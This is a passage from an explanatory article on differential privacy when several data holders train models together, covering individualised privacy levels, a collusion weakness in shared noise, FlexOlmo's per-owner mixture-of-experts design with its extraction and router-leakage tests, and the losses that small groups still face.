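Suppose a trusted party adds the noise for the five hospitals. Four would accept ε = 1, but the fifth insists on 0.2. If all use 0.2, the squared error is 0.95, hardly better than training alone. If the trusted party instead gives the fifth hospital's average a fifth of the weight of the others, one draw of noise meets all five privacy requirements and the error is 0.27, close to the 0.23 they would get if all accepted ε = 1.

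In training by gradients, the server can vary two settings, as *INO-SGD* sets out. For holder n, the Rényi privacy loss is

2 × T × α × q² × C² / σ²

where T is the number of steps, α the order of the Rényi divergence, q the chance that a step uses a given record, C the clipping limit and σ the noise. Everyone shares the same σ, but q or C can differ between holders. Halving either one cuts a holder's privacy loss to a quarter.

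If the server uses a hospital's records less often or clips them more to meet a smaller epsilon, the joint model learns less about that hospital's patients. The hospital still receives the joint model, so individualised guarantees weaken its reason to choose a larger epsilon. They also give the other hospitals one less reason to exclude it.

They also create a new weakness. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (2026) points out that the server sets the shared noise and each group's sampling rate together, based on the privacy levels all members ask for. If many members ask for weak guarantees, the server may lower the noise and protect a strict member mainly by using its records less often. Colluding members could ask for weak guarantees on purpose to cause this. The strict member's formal epsilon stays the same, but less noise masks its records whenever training uses them.

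A hospital could also set different privacy levels within its own dataset, for example to protect a psychiatric diagnosis more strongly than a blood count. *Hybrid-PDP* (2026) enforces privacy limits for each record and each user at the same time. In its experiments, a typical record-level epsilon is 0.25, and some settings tie the level to the record's value. If the level depends on the record's contents, the level must also stay secret.

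### A separate component for each owner

The methods above train one set of parameters on everyone's data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) instead lets each data owner train its own part of a language model. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning it has several interchangeable components, called experts, and a router that selects which of them process each token.

The owners start from a public model with seven billion parameters. Each one copies the parts that serve as an expert, trains the copy on its own data and keeps everything else frozen. Because the owners all build on the same frozen model, their experts work together even though nobody trained them together. Each owner then shares its expert and a short vector that the router uses to identify which texts suit that expert. If an owner leaves, the others delete its expert and the rest of the model continues to work.

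Shi and colleagues tested this with seven datasets that stand in for private collections. The table shows scores on tests in the data owners' specialties and the average score over all tests.

| Test | Public model | The specialised owner's expert alone | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
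| Scientific literature | 48.1 | 52.0 | 54.3 |
| Average of all tests | 42.4 | 29.5 to 41.8 | 52.4 |

The joint model is much better overall, but the owner's expert alone does better in three of the five specialties. Joining therefore benefits an owner that needs a broad model far more than one that needs only its specialty. In a smaller version with four experts, the joint model averaged 47.8, while a similar model trained on the combined data with twice the computation averaged 51.5.

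Data that stays with its owner can still leak, because the expert contains information about it. To test this, the team took the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and had each model continue them ten times. A document counted as extracted if any attempt was at least 90 percent similar to the original. The extraction rate was 1.6 percent for the mathematics expert alone, 0.7 percent for the joint model and 0.1 percent for a public model that had never seen the data.

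Shi and colleagues consider this acceptable for owners who can tolerate a small leak. They recommend that owners with sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy. Each owner can decide this separately, and noise in one expert doesn't change the others' parameters. But they tested only experts trained without noise, so the accuracy of a private expert is unknown and could be poor. Each expert has about four billion parameters and trains on 50 billion tokens, or about 12 tokens per parameter, while good private training from scratch uses at least 1,000 tokens per parameter. Each expert starts from a trained model, which helps, but the gap is large.

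Two newer projects may reduce the loss. Ai2, the institute behind *FlexOlmo*, describes a follow-up called FlexMoRE, developed with a Danish national project. It uses smaller components to run on more accessible hardware, and these should also be less affected by noise. *RAPTOR* (Dm, Le-Duc and colleagues, 2026) improves private training for mixtures of experts by assigning each record to one expert and clipping the experts' gradients separately from the rest of the model. Because each record affects only one expert in a layer, updating all of them uses no more of the privacy budget than updating one. At ε = 1, 4 and 8, this raised accuracy by up to 3.24 points over standard private training. The records all came from one dataset, so the test did not cover data from separate owners.

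The router vector can also leak information about private data. Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026), in *MetaMoE*, object that it reveals the average of the model's numerical representations of an owner's private documents. Each document affects this average more when the dataset is small. Shi and colleagues adjust the vector during training, so it isn't exactly that average. Jiang and colleagues mix 500 public examples into the average to dilute each private one. Their method isn't differentially private because it adds no noise, and part of their argument assumes that an attacker doesn't know the size of the dataset. It also leaves the experts unprotected.

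On three image collections, their method averaged 94.5 percent accuracy and *FlexOlmo*'s averaged 92.9 percent. When they removed all public images related to the owners' specialties, their method fell only to 93.8 percent, while *FlexOlmo*'s fell to 89.4 percent. Unusual private data thus makes it harder to combine experts, even without noise.

Using separate components also changes whom the noise harms. Noise in one expert mainly degrades the joint model in its owner's specialty, so an owner that relies on the joint model there has a reason to limit the noise. But an owner can keep a clean copy of its expert for its own use and share a noisy one. The noise then barely affects the owner, so the owner has the same reason to add too much noise as a hospital that combines noisy messages with its own clean records.

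### What small groups still lose

Sharing the noise helps small hospitals a lot, but they still need enough partners. At ε = 0.1 with 100 records each, the plain average needs 77 hospitals to beat training alone with local noise, and ten with shared noise. Five hospitals with shared noise would still have an error of 3.2, about three times that of training alone.

Holder-level privacy still requires too much noise for such groups. For five hospitals at ε = 1, even a single shared noise draw needs a standard deviation of about 17, while the values span only 20. The plain average would beat training alone only with about 88 or more hospitals.

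The HIV study suggests what small groups could achieve with a real model. Its break-even level for the worst-protected city was between ε = 8 and ε = 22. If the cities had securely combined their noisy gradients at every step, the noise from all 13 would have protected each one. A simple Gaussian calculation then puts the break-even level between about ε = 2 and ε = 5, a much stronger guarantee but still weaker than ε = 1.

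Some of the loss remains even with central noise and plentiful data. VaultGemma, for example, performs worse than the noise-free model of the same size. Hospitals can narrow such a gap by starting from a public model, but they mostly want to add information the public model lacks, such as data on rare diseases and unusual patients. These cases appear in few records, so a strong privacy guarantee keeps the model from learning much of the information in them, whoever adds the noise.
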